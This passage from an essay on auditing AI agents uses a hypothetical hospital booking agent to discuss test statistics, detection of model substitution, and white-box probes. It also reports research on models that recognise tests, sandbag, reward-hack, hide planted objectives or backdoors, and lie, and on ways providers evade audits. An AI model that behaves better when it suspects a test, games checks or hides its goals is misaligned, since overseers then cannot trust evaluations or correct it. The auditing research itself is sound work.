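- R4b: The agent always offers the earliest free slot at the right clinic for the patient's level of urgency.
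- R4c: The agent never mentions the hospital's paid services unless the patient asks about them.
- R4d: If a patient declines two offers, the agent passes her to booking staff within one working hour.

All four requirements are safety properties. The agent that moved 180 patients' appointments met R1 to R3 but would have violated R4a. An auditor could check R4a from the calendar's change log and the record of approvals. Checking R4b requires more evidence, because the auditor has to know which slots were free at the time of each offer.

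The new duties are easier to check than R4, but an agent can meet them and still fail the patient. Suppose the earliest free slot is at 7:10 in the morning at a site forty miles away, and the patient has no car. She declines it and the next slot, which is at the same site. The agent passes her to booking staff, who are busy and leave her in a queue. The agent has met all four duties, but she has no appointment. The hospital could add rules about travel, childcare and interpreters, but the list would still have gaps, as the hospital's contract with the vendor does. Training the agent to score well on the listed duties would also draw effort away from whatever the list omits, as a bonus for fast offers would.

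An agent can also keep every duty for the wrong reason. Two agents could send identical messages throughout an audit, with one offering early slots because its training made it responsive to patients' needs, and the other because its training made it responsive to signs that someone is recording the conversation. Both satisfy R4a to R4d, but they may behave very differently once those signs disappear, or in a case the duties do not cover. The original R4 excluded the second agent, although nobody could have enforced that requirement from the messages alone.

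Customers and courts mostly judge conduct, so being unable to check an agent's motives may seem unimportant. A contract dispute usually depends on what the parties said and did. Conduct is also enough to check an appointment confirmation, because if the doctor sees the patient at 10:40 as confirmed, nobody needs to know why the agent booked her in.

Judging an agent by its conduct works less well before launch, when there is little conduct to judge. The hospital wants to know what the agent will do next winter, with patients and staff shortages that no test included. Knowing why the agent behaved well in the tests would help predict that. Judging conduct also fails when patients never notice a breach, and compensation may come too late if a delay has made an illness worse.

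Courts sometimes look beyond conduct too. Fraud differs from an honest mistake largely in what the speaker knew or intended. Suppose the agent tells patients that there are no earlier slots when three are free. The statement is false whatever the cause, and the hospital must correct it. But the remedy and any penalty may depend on whether the vendor told the agent to keep those slots for private patients or the calendar link had failed. An outsider can sometimes make progress on that question by looking for the kind of contradiction Singh mentions. If the agent offered one of the three slots to a private patient in the same minute, a failed calendar link is an unlikely explanation.

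## What testing from the outside can establish

Suppose the auditor, with only black-box access to the booking agent, spends a month posing as callers who want someone else's record. The agent leaks nothing in 3,000 conversations. The hospital will want to know how many leaks to expect once real patients start calling.

### What 3,000 clean tests show

Let p be the share of conversations in which the agent leaks a record. If the trials are independent, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The auditor looks for the value of p at which such a run would happen only 5% of the time:

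(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 3,000 clean trials, the 95% upper bound on the leak rate is about 1 in 1,000. At 10,000 conversations a week, the hospital could still have 10 leaks a week.

The agent may be much better than that, since a rate of zero also fits the results. But an agent that leaks once in 10,000 conversations, or about once a week at this hospital, would have a 74% chance of passing all 3,000 tests. A single leak in the tests would have refuted R1 and raised the upper bound to about 1.6 in 1,000.

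The calculation fails if the trials are not independent. A tester might write 30 questions and have software reword each one 100 times. If the agent treats every version of a question alike, those 3,000 conversations amount to 30 trials, and the upper bound is about 10%.

The bound also applies only to callers like the ones in the sample. Someone who wants to steal records will look for a wording that works and then use it to request every patient's records. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) reports that in a test of GPT-5.5, the UK AI Security Institute found one attack pattern that worked across the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied. Against such attackers, the useful measure is the skill and money needed to find the first leak. The playbook recommends testing safeguards with the strongest credible attack under a stated budget.

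### Failure rates too low to test

The hospital may want to know that the agent leaks less than once a year. That is less than one leak in 520,000 conversations, so the auditor would need about 1.56 million trials without a leak. Software can simulate that many callers, but someone has to check the transcripts for leaks. If an automatic grader wrongly flags one harmless conversation in 1,000, staff will have about 1,560 false alarms to read. More trials will not reveal a kind of leak that the grader always overlooks.

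Aircraft engineers faced a harder version of this problem decades ago. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must fail no more than about once in a billion hours. To show this by the 3/n rule, a tester would need three billion hours without a failure. That would take about 340,000 years with one copy of the software running, or 340 years with a thousand.

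Butler and Finelli argued that having separate teams write several versions of a program, and using the majority output, doesn't avoid the testing needed to confirm a very low failure rate. If two programs each fail once in 100,000 trials and their failures are independent, both will fail on the same trial only once in 10 billion, but confirming that independence requires the same testing. The same objection applies if the hospital's vendor adds a second AI model to screen the agent's messages. Both models may have learned from similar text and may miss the same leak, so the vendor can't simply multiply their failure rates.

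Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, showed how little a clean record promises about the future. If the tester starts with no opinion about the failure rate, a system that has run for some period without failing has only about an even chance of surviving another period of the same length. For the booking agent, a tester who begins by treating every leak rate as equally likely would calculate the chance of a clean first week as follows:

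(3,000 + 1) / (3,000 + 10,000 + 1) ≈ 23%

A tester would get a higher figure with good reasons for optimism, if, for example, the vendor had run the same agent in forty other hospitals. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that evidence from different sources can be combined, but concluded that even the combined evidence cannot establish the extreme reliability that the most critical software needs.

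R1 may be easier to ensure through design than through testing. If the vendor's code fetches a record only after checking the caller's identity, the model cannot quote a record it has not received. The auditor would have to read the code to confirm that it works this way.

### How many patients R3 needs

Suppose the hospital makes R3 measurable by comparing the share of patients in each ethnic group who get a new slot within 14 days. The auditor takes n patients from each of two groups and finds shares p₁ and p₂. The 95% margin of error for the gap between them is:

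1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

When both shares are near one half, this simplifies to 1.96 × √(0.5/n). For a margin of 2 percentage points:

n = 0.5 × (1.96 / 0.02)² ≈ 4,800 patients per group

A margin of 1 point would take four times as many. If only about 5% of patients in each group got a slot in time, about 900 per group would give a margin of 2 points, but a 2-point gap would then be far more serious.

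An auditor also needs a larger sample to detect a gap reliably than to estimate it with a margin of error equal to the gap. With 4,800 patients per group, the margin of error is about 2 points, and the auditor would miss a true gap of 2 points about half the time. The auditor needs about 9,800 patients per group for an 80% chance of detecting it.

Small groups are difficult to test in practice because collecting enough cases takes a long time. If a group makes up 4% of patients and the hospital has 2,000 cancellations a week, it takes 60 weeks to collect 4,800 of its members. The auditor can halve that time by using a much larger comparison group, because nearly all the remaining uncertainty then comes from the smaller group. But if the laboratory replaces the model during those 30 weeks, the sample will mix the behaviour of two different systems.

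### Whether tests resemble use

A clean test record predicts little if real patients behave differently from the auditor's callers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an "evaluation gap" between pre-release tests and real-world performance. It mentions error-prone models that scored about as well on benchmarks as more reliable ones. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* that it is very difficult to make results informative beyond the settings tested.

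SWE-bench Verified is a set of real software problems in which automatic tests decide whether an agent's code counts as a solution. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, found in *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) that project maintainers would reject roughly half of the code that passed, even after adjusting for noise in the maintainers' own decisions. According to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*, four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones may do better. The tested agents also could not revise their work after feedback, as a human programmer would, so METR does not treat the result as a basic limit on their ability. The result still shows that a buyer who takes a 60% score to mean that an agent will solve 60% of their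 problems will overestimate the agent.

Results also depend on the harness, which is the set of prompts, tools, memory and control software around a model. OpenAI cites a UK AI Security Institute test of hacking ability in which performance rose by up to 59% when the testers let the model process 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words) instead of 10 million. Scores can also be too high. METR first estimated that GPT-5.4 could complete tasks that take people about 13 hours. The estimate fell to about 6 hours when METR excluded successes achieved by exploiting flaws in the tests.

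In the hospital's case, the auditor should therefore test the finished agent with the vendor's prompt and a working calendar. Test results for the laboratory's bare model are a poor substitute. The auditor should also read the logs of the agent's actions, as *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends. A log might show that the agent found a patient an early slot by deleting a receptionist's note that reserved it for someone else.

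Asking the agent what it would do is no substitute for observing its behavior. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) argues that a valid test must put an agent in a realistic environment with genuine opportunities to misbehave. The auditor could copy the hospital's calendar, remove a senior doctor from the copy for two weeks and watch whether the agent moves other patients' appointments.

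Real conversations make better test material than invented ones, at least for chatbots. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), by researchers at OpenAI, describes a method that replays earlier conversations with a new model and counts undesirable responses. The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* reports that the team used about 1.3 million conversations and four models of the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, the researchers recorded their predictions and later compared them with rates in actual use. According to the researchers' post, when the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, only slightly better than chance.

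A simpler forecast, that the new model will misbehave as often as the old one, is harder to beat. In the categories with large changes, the paper reports a smaller error than this forecast in 8 of 11 cases. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since 11 tosses of a fair coin would give at least 8 heads about one time in nine. Results across all categories were more mixed, according to a blog summary, *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* (2026).

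Outsiders will struggle to use this method because, as OpenAI acknowledges, laboratories usually cannot share private conversations with independent researchers. OpenAI tried WildChat, a public collection of chats, instead, and PulseAugur's *OpenAI unveils deployment simulation to predict AI model behavior* quotes the company as finding it less precise but still useful. The researchers write that agents that use tools are the hardest case, because their behaviour depends on things outside the conversation. The hospital is better placed than most outsiders because it has its own messages and old calendars. But if the new agent offers Thursday where last year's clerk offered Monday, the hospital cannot tell from its records how the patient would have answered.

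Time also limits what outsiders can try. NPR reports that SecureBio, a non-profit that tests models' biological knowledge, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. SecureBio narrowed its assessment to fit. A voluntary standard for evaluators says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

### Whether the customer gets the model the auditor tested

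The hospital's vendor reaches its rented model through an API, a connection over which software sends prompts and receives replies. Neither the vendor nor the auditor can see which model produces the replies. A provider can save money by serving a smaller model, or by quantising the right one, which means storing its weights with less numerical precision.

Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, turned this suspicion into a statistical test. The auditor sends the same prompts to the API and to a trusted copy of the model, and collects several replies to each prompt from both. Models choose their words partly at random, so even identical models give different replies. The test asks whether replies from the two sources differ more than replies from the same source do. It measures the similarity of two replies by counting the positions at which their text matches, and then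 calculates:

D = (average similarity within the trusted replies) + (average similarity within the API's replies) − 2 × (average similarity between the two sets)

If both sets come from the same model, D should be close to zero. Suppose two replies from the same set match in 12 places on average, but two replies from different sets match in only 9. Then D is 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. To test whether 6 is more than chance would produce, the auditor can shuffle the replies between the two sets many times and recalculate D after each shuffle.

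In simulations, Gao and colleagues gave models 25 fragments of Wikipedia text to continue and collected an average of 10 continuations of each. The test detected changes such as quantisation and watermarking (a hidden statistical pattern that marks text as machine-written) with a median power of 77.4%, meaning it caught a typical change about three times in four. It detected the mildest quantisation much less often.

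They then tested 31 endpoints, each one company's service for one model, in the summer of 2024. The endpoints came from nine companies and served four of Meta's Llama models. Meta had published the models' weights, so a trusted copy was available for comparison. Eleven endpoints deviated from Meta's weights. Perplexity's endpoints failed on every set of prompts, while Azure's and Together AI's passed on all of them. Testing an endpoint on one set of prompts cost no more than a dollar. The paper discloses that Liang is a co-founder of Together AI and states that no provider saw the results before publication. The code and data are public, so others can check the method.

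A deviation doesn't prove that a company swapped the model, because the company may have quantised or watermarked the right one, or made a mistake in the settings that control how the model picks words. Customers still have reason to care, because some deviations were large. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's original about as much as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (Cai, Shi and colleagues, 2025) studied providers that try to hide a model substitution. When software trained to recognise a model's style had to distinguish a quantised model from the original, it was right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. Asking a model for its name revealed its family at best, and a hidden instruction could change the answer. When a provider used a quantised model for only a fifth of requests, the test from Gao and colleagues also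 did no better than chance. Comparing the probabilities the model assigned to each word gave a stronger signal, but this needs grey-box access, and many providers disclose few or none of these probabilities. Secure hardware can prove which program a chip is running, and Cai and colleagues considered it the most robust remedy, provided that companies adopt it.

Later tests extract more information from the text alone. In *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test*, Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) ask the API for one reply to each prompt and generate many replies with a trusted copy of the model. They score how typical each reply is and rank the API's reply among the others. If the models are the same, the ranks should spread evenly from lowest to highest over many prompts. Because the method uses ordinary-looking questions and asks each only once, a provider can't easily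 tell an audit from normal use. The test outperformed the one from Gao and colleagues in every setting that Zhu and colleagues tried.

*API-TAIL* (2026), a preprint from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, identifies a problem with both methods. Honest providers also change settings, for example by adding standing instructions or discouraging repetition, and a test that allows for all these changes may no longer catch dishonest providers. When the researchers recalibrated the two older tests to allow for such changes, neither had any power to detect a provider that used a different model for 10% of 200 requests.

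A change of settings tends to shift all the replies together, while a partial swap produces a few odd ones. Their own method therefore adjusts for the common shift first, then counts the replies that are still very improbable under the claimed model. At 26 endpoints that served only the claimed model, the false-alarm rate never exceeded 6.9%. With 200 requests, the method detected a 10% substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. But in one of the other three, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, it detected nothing even with 400 requests. The hospital would probably mind that swap less than a swap to a much weaker model, but some patients would still be using a different system from the one the auditor's tests describe.

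These methods need a copy of the claimed model's weights, which an auditor does not have for closed models such as GPT or Claude. *KBF* (2026) instead compares a reseller's API with the developer's official one, using questions at the edge of what a model knows. It detected all 155 substitutions in its trials and raised no false alarms on 16 controls without a substitution. With so few controls, the actual false-alarm rate could still be as high as 17%.

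Substitution looks most serious among resellers. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined "shadow APIs", unofficial services that sell access to well-known models where official access is expensive or unavailable. It found 17 such services in the code behind 187 research papers and tested 24 endpoints at three of them. Eleven of the 24 failed a test that identifies a model from its answers to selected questions. On a medical examination, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through the official API and about 37% through the three resellers.

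Zhang and colleagues also ran both tests on endpoints they had built, where they knew the true model. The test from Gao and colleagues missed 18.67% of substitutions, and the identification test missed 5%. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn that passing either test does not certify that a provider serves the model faithfully. Ordinary benchmarks can also miss a substitution. One reseller appeared to use a small open model that scored within 2 percentage points of the model it replaced on a set of difficult science questions, but did much worse at competition mathematics.

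The AI laboratory is the official source of the hospital's closed model, so the auditor has no independent copy to compare it with. The auditor can still check whether the service changes by using the API's earlier replies as the reference, as Gao and colleagues suggest. It could save replies on the day of the audit and repeat the same prompts every month. A significant difference would mean that the audit may no longer apply, though the auditor would not know what the laboratory had changed. The vendor can also change its prompt or code without changing the model, so the auditor should collect replies from the finished agent as well.

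### When behaviour changes under test

Even the right model, tested with realistic cases, may behave differently because someone is testing it. Volkswagen's diesel cars are the best-known example of this behaviour. In 2014, researchers at West Virginia University published emissions measurements from two of these cars, taken while driving on American roads. Both cars had met the legal limit for nitrogen oxides in the laboratory, but one emitted up to 35 times that limit on the road. A BMW in the same study mostly stayed within the limit on the road, so road driving alone did not explain the excess. In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen's software recognised the official test and ran the emissions controls fully only during it.

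More laboratory tests would not have exposed the fraud, because the cars would have passed them all. Similarly, 3,000 clean conversations put an upper bound on the booking agent's leak rate only under test conditions. If the agent behaves differently with real callers, three million more tests of the same kind would not reveal it.

AI developers can also tailor answers to auditors. Vadlamani and colleagues cite Volkswagen's emissions cheating as a warning about benchmarks, along with a 1990s dispute between the software company Pendragon and Sun Microsystems over a benchmark called CaffeineMark.

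An AI model can produce the same effect without any instruction from its developer, because models sometimes recognise tests. OpenAI reports that Apollo, an outside evaluator, told GPT-5.5, in effect, that high scores might lead its developers to remove some of its knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, so it showed little sign of underperforming on purpose. But in 52% of the samples, Apollo found moderate or strong signs in the model's written reasoning that it suspected a test of its alignment. The figure was 0% in comparison cases without that threat. The model may have answered correctly because it suspected a test, or it might have done so anyway. A tester with black-box access would have seen only the answers, not the signs that the model suspected a test.

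Researchers disagree about how worrying this is. In an open statement quoted by NPR, OpenAI's Dan Selsam says that evaluators are losing the ability to test models when the models believe nobody is watching. Mallen sees fairly strong evidence that current systems do not game their tasks in pursuit of any long-term goal. Both may be right, since a model can notice a test without having a plan to exploit it. Mallen's point makes deliberate deception less of a worry, but a model that is more careful when it notices a test would still give the hospital too good an impression.

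### Making tests harder to recognise

Realistic material helps keep a model from recognizing a test. *OpenAI's Deployment Simulation Extends Pre-Deployment Risk Assessment to Agentic Coding* reports that GPT-5.2 judged 5.4% of real conversations, 5.1% of replayed ones and nearly all SWE-bench problems to be tests. The similar rates for real and replayed conversations suggest that the model could hardly tell them apart. Tests of agents need convincing calendars and files as well as messages.

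After launch, the auditor can also test without warning by having testers contact the agent at random times and pose as ordinary patients, much as mystery shoppers do in stores. The vendor then can't prepare for a known audit week. But the testers need patient records to ask about, so someone at the hospital has to create fictional patients and keep them secret. The testers' bookings also take slots from real patients until the auditor cancels them, which limits how many calls the hospital will allow. The auditor also can't test how the agent copes with a flu epidemic unless one happens.

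Samples of real traffic avoid most of these problems. If the auditor picks 3,000 real conversations at random and finds no leak, the upper bound is again about 1 in 1,000, but it now applies to real callers during that period. The auditor should choose the conversations only after the hospital has stored them, so that nobody knows in advance which ones it will read. Vadlamani and colleagues propose continuous monitoring of this kind, with a statistical limit on how often the system may break a requirement. They warn that the correct answer may arrive late or never, and that automatic filtering of large logs introduces errors. Sampling also begins only after real patients have faced the risk, and it reduces their privacy further by exposing their conversations to another reader.

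Whoever keeps the logs could alter them, so it helps if the auditor can check them against information that the vendor does not expect it to have. The auditor could phone 300 patients who had cancelled appointments, ask when the agent offered them a new slot and compare their answers with the vendor's log. If someone had falsified 2% of the entries, the chance that all 300 sampled entries were genuine would be about 0.2%. The sample has to stay secret, because a vendor that learned which patients the auditor would phone could falsify only other patients' entries. Some patients will misremember the date, so the auditor has to tolerate small differences, and falsifications that small could go undetected. The calls also work better for R2 than for R1, because a patient usually knows when a message arrived but not whether the agent read her test results to someone else.

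## What access to the inside of a system adds

Phoning patients would test the vendor's log, but it would reveal little about the model that wrote the messages. The laboratory might be willing to let the hospital's auditor look inside that model. Each step would reveal some of the laboratory's secrets, so the laboratory will want to know what the auditor could learn this way but not by talking to the agent.

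Casper and colleagues argued in 2024 that auditors need more than black-box access, which lets them only query a system and see its outputs. Black-box tests can reveal a failure but cannot rule one out, and the auditor's choice of questions biases the result. A black-box auditor also can't test a safety filter separately from the model behind it, or rely on a language model's explanation of its own decision, because such explanations often don't match how the model reached it. At the time, nearly all publicly known outside audits of leading models were black-box. Casper and colleagues feared that this would become the norm, and that weak audits would lead people to trust systems more than they should.

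*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because outputs are direct evidence of how the system behaves in practice. An auditor who finds something odd in the weights still has to show that it affects the outputs patients receive. This position is compatible with the case for deeper access, which would supplement the auditor's queries.

### What an auditor can ask with each kind of access

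With grey-box access, the auditor can find out how close the agent came to failing. It multiplies the probabilities that the model gave to the successive tokens of a reply:

P(reply) = P(first token) × P(second token, given the first) × P(third token, given the first two) × …

Suppose a caller asks about a neighbour and the agent refuses to answer. The auditor looks up how likely the model was to reply "She has diabetes" instead, and finds that it gave the three words probabilities of 0.001, 0.2 and 0.1. It would give that reply about once in every 50,000 times it was asked the question. Without these probabilities, the auditor would need 150,000 tests without a leak to set an upper bound that low. However, the calculation covers only one wording of one leak, and there are many others. More practically, the auditor can use the probabilities to search for questions that cause the leak, by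 changing the caller's question slightly, keeping any change that makes the leak more likely, and repeating.

With white-box access, the auditor can calculate the gradient, which shows how much a small change in each part of the input would raise the probability of a leak, instead of guessing which change to try. This works best on images because pixels, unlike words, can change by tiny amounts. For text, the auditor uses the gradient to choose possible replacement words and then tests them. The resulting prompts often look like gibberish that no human tester would think of. Attackers can sometimes succeed without access to the target's internals. Casper and colleagues report that several of the most effective attacks on GPT-4 and Claude 2 came from a white-box attack on an open model, which also worked on the closed ones.

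The auditor can also change the activations directly. If the agent still leaks nothing when the auditor pushes its activations in the most dangerous directions, that is stronger evidence for R1 than a list of prompts that didn't make it leak. A leak is harder to interpret, because the push may have put the model into a state that no caller could produce.

White-box access also helps test whether the model uses a patient's ethnicity, a question behind R3. Casper and colleagues give a similar example about politics, in which an auditor trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict from a model's activations whether the user is conservative or liberal. If the probe fails, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics, although the probe may be too weak. A successful probe is weaker evidence that the model is tailoring its answers, because the model's activations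 can contain information about a user that doesn't affect those answers.

An auditor can test whether a concept affects a model's decision by shifting the model's activations towards that concept and seeing whether the decision changes. *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026) describes a method of this kind that often found substantial bias where a black-box test, which uses only inputs and outputs, had found little. A different black-box test then confirmed the risk, so evidence of the bias was also available from outside the model.

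An auditor who can train the model further on new examples (fine-tuning) can test whether it still has abilities that the developer tried to suppress. Casper and colleagues cite experiments in which fine-tuning on a few harmful examples almost completely undid a model's safety training. This test matters much more for a model that may be able to explain how to make a pathogen than for a booking agent, because someone who stole the weights could remove the safety training in the same way.

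Even with all the weights, the auditor might not learn why the agent told patients there were no earlier slots when three were free. The vendor's prompt might quickly explain it, if it contains an instruction to keep slots for private patients. Access to prompts, training data and internal test results is called outside-the-box access, and it lets an auditor find out how a fault arose and who knew about it. Audits of widely used training datasets have uncovered child-abuse material that others had overlooked. If the auditor learns that the laboratory used an unrepresentative group of people to produce training examples, the auditor knows which biases to test for first. The laboratory's internal test results would show what nobody has tested yet, and whether managers knew of a problem before release.

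### Searching for planted behaviour

Researchers test the value of access with auditing games, in which they train a model to have a hidden flaw and ask people who don't know what it is to find it. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to seek high scores by exploiting flaws in the grading used during training, and to conceal this aim. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, *AuditBench*, 2026). Those three had access to the weights and training data, while the team that failed had only API access (Goyal, Cen and Ho, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, 2026).

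The result favours deeper access, but four teams is a very small sample. If access made no difference and exactly one team was bound to fail, there would still be a one in four chance that it was the API team. The game also doesn't show how much of the value came from the weights and how much from the training data.

Human teams can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first round. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced them with an AI agent, which can repeat the investigation. They made 56 versions of Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattery or a secret loyalty to a country. They implanted the behaviours with either example conversations or documents describing them, and used a weaker or a stronger form of training to stop the models from confessing. The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models.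 It made ten guesses at the end of each run, and the run counted as a success if any guess was right.

The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary chat alone, and in 58% with its best tool. That tool used a second model to write many opening passages, which the target then continued as plain text outside the chat format. Sheshadri and colleagues class the tool as black-box because it does not need access to the activations, but a customer with only a chat window could not use it.

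White-box tools helped less. On models that had learned their behaviour from documents and had the weaker training against confession, five such tools raised the success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on average. On models with the stronger training against confession, they lowered it by nearly 4 percentage points.

The tools often produced relevant evidence that the investigator failed to use. One model tended to write code that passed known tests without solving the problem. A tool that splits activations into recognisable features pointed to the format of competitive programming problems, but the investigator kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. But on a model that was secretly hostile to AI regulation, the same tool raised the number of successful runs from 1 in 16 to 8 in 16, while two of the black-box tools reached 15 in 16.

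These results show that activations are of little use to an investigator who can't interpret them. A stronger investigator might do better with the same tools, so the results don't show that white-box access is useless. Sheshadri and colleagues cite another game in which black-box access was not enough to identify models that underperformed on purpose. All these flaws were planted, and *Would this change your answer?* (2026) notes that it is unclear whether tools that help find implanted behaviours help as much with ones that arise naturally.

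For simpler models, queries can be enough. In *Auditing black-box clinical prediction models with a large language model*, Liu and Yang (2026) trained models to predict how stroke patients would fare and planted a flaw in each of 24 copies. Some copies underestimated the risk for one group of patients, some counted a known risk factor in the wrong direction, and in others the predicted risk jumped at an implausible point. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, which could see only the models' predictions, audited every copy three times, along with eight clean models. It found the planted flaw in 69 of 72 runs. A script written by researchers who knew the three kinds of flaw found all 24.

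Liu and Yang also let the auditor inspect the weights of two clean neural networks. With the weights, the auditor's description reproduced 95.1% of the variation in the networks' predictions, compared with 94.7% from queries alone. Access to the weights made almost no difference, though two networks are too few to settle much. False alarms were a bigger problem. Of 1,089 reported problems that a program could check, 60% failed the check. Most of those were real but small irregularities, and about 15% of the reports had no basis in the model.

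The stroke models take 25 inputs, and each group whose risk they underestimated contained at least 6% of patients, so an auditor can find these groups by systematically trying combinations of inputs. The booking agent, however, accepts any text, so a flaw in its model could depend on a single phrase that testers never type.

Some planted flaws may be impossible to find with any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a developer can plant a flaw that no efficient black-box test will find, provided that secure digital signatures exist. In certain simple networks, the flaw stays hidden even from an auditor who has the weights and training data, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. This second result does not cover today's large language models, so it does not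 show that their auditors must fail. But no auditor can promise that white-box access will expose every flaw a dishonest developer might plant. Auditors might still discover the fraud by watching the training or talking to the staff who did it.

### Exchanging access for queries and computing power

A laboratory that refuses to show its activations might offer the auditor more queries instead. Goyal, Cen and Ho measured when the extra queries would make up for the missing access. They simulated three kinds of audit, using a probe as the auditor. In each, they varied together how much of the model the probe had access to, how many queries it could use, and how large it was, which represented the auditor's computing power. If two combinations give equally accurate audits, the laboratory and the auditor can negotiate which to use.

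**Fairness gaps.** The probe had to estimate how differently a model treats two groups:

gap = |average prediction for group 1 − average prediction for group 2|

The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers with five inputs each, and gave the probe between 4 and 100 queries per estimate. With a reasonably large probe, more queries reduced the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, on a scale where 1 is the largest possible gap. A larger probe reduced it by 0.02 to 0.10, while more access reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is defined by the model's outputs, so an auditor who can see enough of them has little need for the activations. To check R3, the hospital's auditor should ask for the waiting times of more patients before asking for the weights.

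**Substituted answers.** The developer cheats by answering the auditor's query with the model's response to a different one. The hospital's auditor might ask how the agent would treat one patient and receive the answer for another. The researchers used 1,500 small classifiers and chose each substitute to reverse the model's prediction while keeping its confidence about the same.

They measured success by AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". Suppose the probe gives every response a suspicion score, and someone picks one substituted and one honest response at random. Then:

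AUROC = P(the substituted response scores higher) + ½ × P(the scores are equal)

A value of 0.5 is no better than tossing a coin, and 1 means that every substituted response scores higher than every honest one.

With only the predictions as input, the probe's AUROC stayed at about 0.50, regardless of its size or the number of queries. A bare "yes" could be the answer to almost any query. The numerical score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. Among the hidden layers, which lie between a neural network's input and output, the one nearest the output added another 0.06, the middle one almost nothing, and the one nearest the input 0.05. Together these raised the average to about 0.69, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable. Using more than about 100 queries per model brought little further benefit.

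In this experiment, the cheating developer reported genuine activations, but for the wrong input. A more determined developer could fabricate the activations. Goyal and colleagues expect this to be harder than changing one answer, because the numbers in many layers would have to be consistent, but the auditor would need a capable probe and many samples to detect it.

**Lies.** For the third audit, the researchers used four open language models with 24 to 72 billion weights. In some conversations, they instructed the model to deceive the user about whether a statement was true. A reply counted as a lie if the model then answered wrongly about a statement it otherwise got right. The probe had access to the user's question and the reply, but not the instruction.

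| What the probe could use | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| 3,000 transcripts, no hidden layers | 0.90 |
| 100 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.92 |
| 3,000 transcripts, one hidden layer | 0.98 |

Access to one hidden layer therefore helped the probe more than 2,900 extra transcripts did. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 to the probe's score on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. The probe scored 0.91 from the text alone on Google's Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral's model, where more transcripts could make up for the missing layers. A rule about access that suits one model may therefore be too strict or too lax for another.

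A detector with a very high AUROC can still raise many false alarms when lies are rare. A detector with an AUROC of 0.99 might catch 95% of lies and flag 5% of honest replies. If 10 of the hospital's 10,000 weekly conversations contained a lie, the detector would flag nine or ten of them, along with about 500 honest conversations.

The probes also did much worse on kinds of lie they had not been trained on, such as a model denying that it knew an answer after the user had stated a harmful purpose, or claiming the opposite of how it had previously described itself. With access to every layer and the most training transcripts, average AUROC fell from 0.99 on familiar kinds of lie to 0.67 on unfamiliar ones. For one unfamiliar kind it was close to chance, and extra access made the result worse. More training transcripts also tended to lower performance slightly. Goyal and colleagues suggest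 that the probes had partly learned to recognise when a model was following an order to lie. If the booking agent misled patients for some other reason, such a probe might miss it.

The fairness and substitution results come from tiny classifiers, so they are weak evidence about what auditors of large models need. The researchers could also train the probes on known right answers, whereas a real auditor would first have to collect confirmed lies. But a better method might achieve more with the same access, so the results are only a lower limit on what each combination allows. The experiments did not include access to weights or training data, which the successful teams had in the hidden-objective game.

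### Levels of assurance

An auditor who has a model's weights may still have to rely on the company's claim that this is the model it sells. The four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) in *Frontier AI Auditing* therefore cover the company's conduct as well as its models.

| Level | What the audit requires | What the auditor should detect | What could still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks, API access, heavy reliance on the company's statements | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal, glaring gaps between policy and documents | Abilities that take skill to bring out, any deliberate concealment |
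| AAL-2, moderate | Months of work, mainly direct evidence, the company's detailed safety argument, a check that customers get the audited model | Negligence, selective reporting of test results, gaps between policy and practice | Problems outside the samples, secret training runs, sophisticated fraud |
| AAL-3, high | Several years, white-box access to all models, training data, records of computing use, internal messages and staff | Most concealment, large undisclosed training runs | Tampering with the monitoring itself, collusion, compromised hardware |
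| AAL-4, very high | Continuous work by several independently selected teams, tamper-evident logs, checks on the chips, inspections at short notice | Deliberate deception, including fairly small hidden training runs | Wholly new methods of evasion, unknown flaws in well-studied cryptography |

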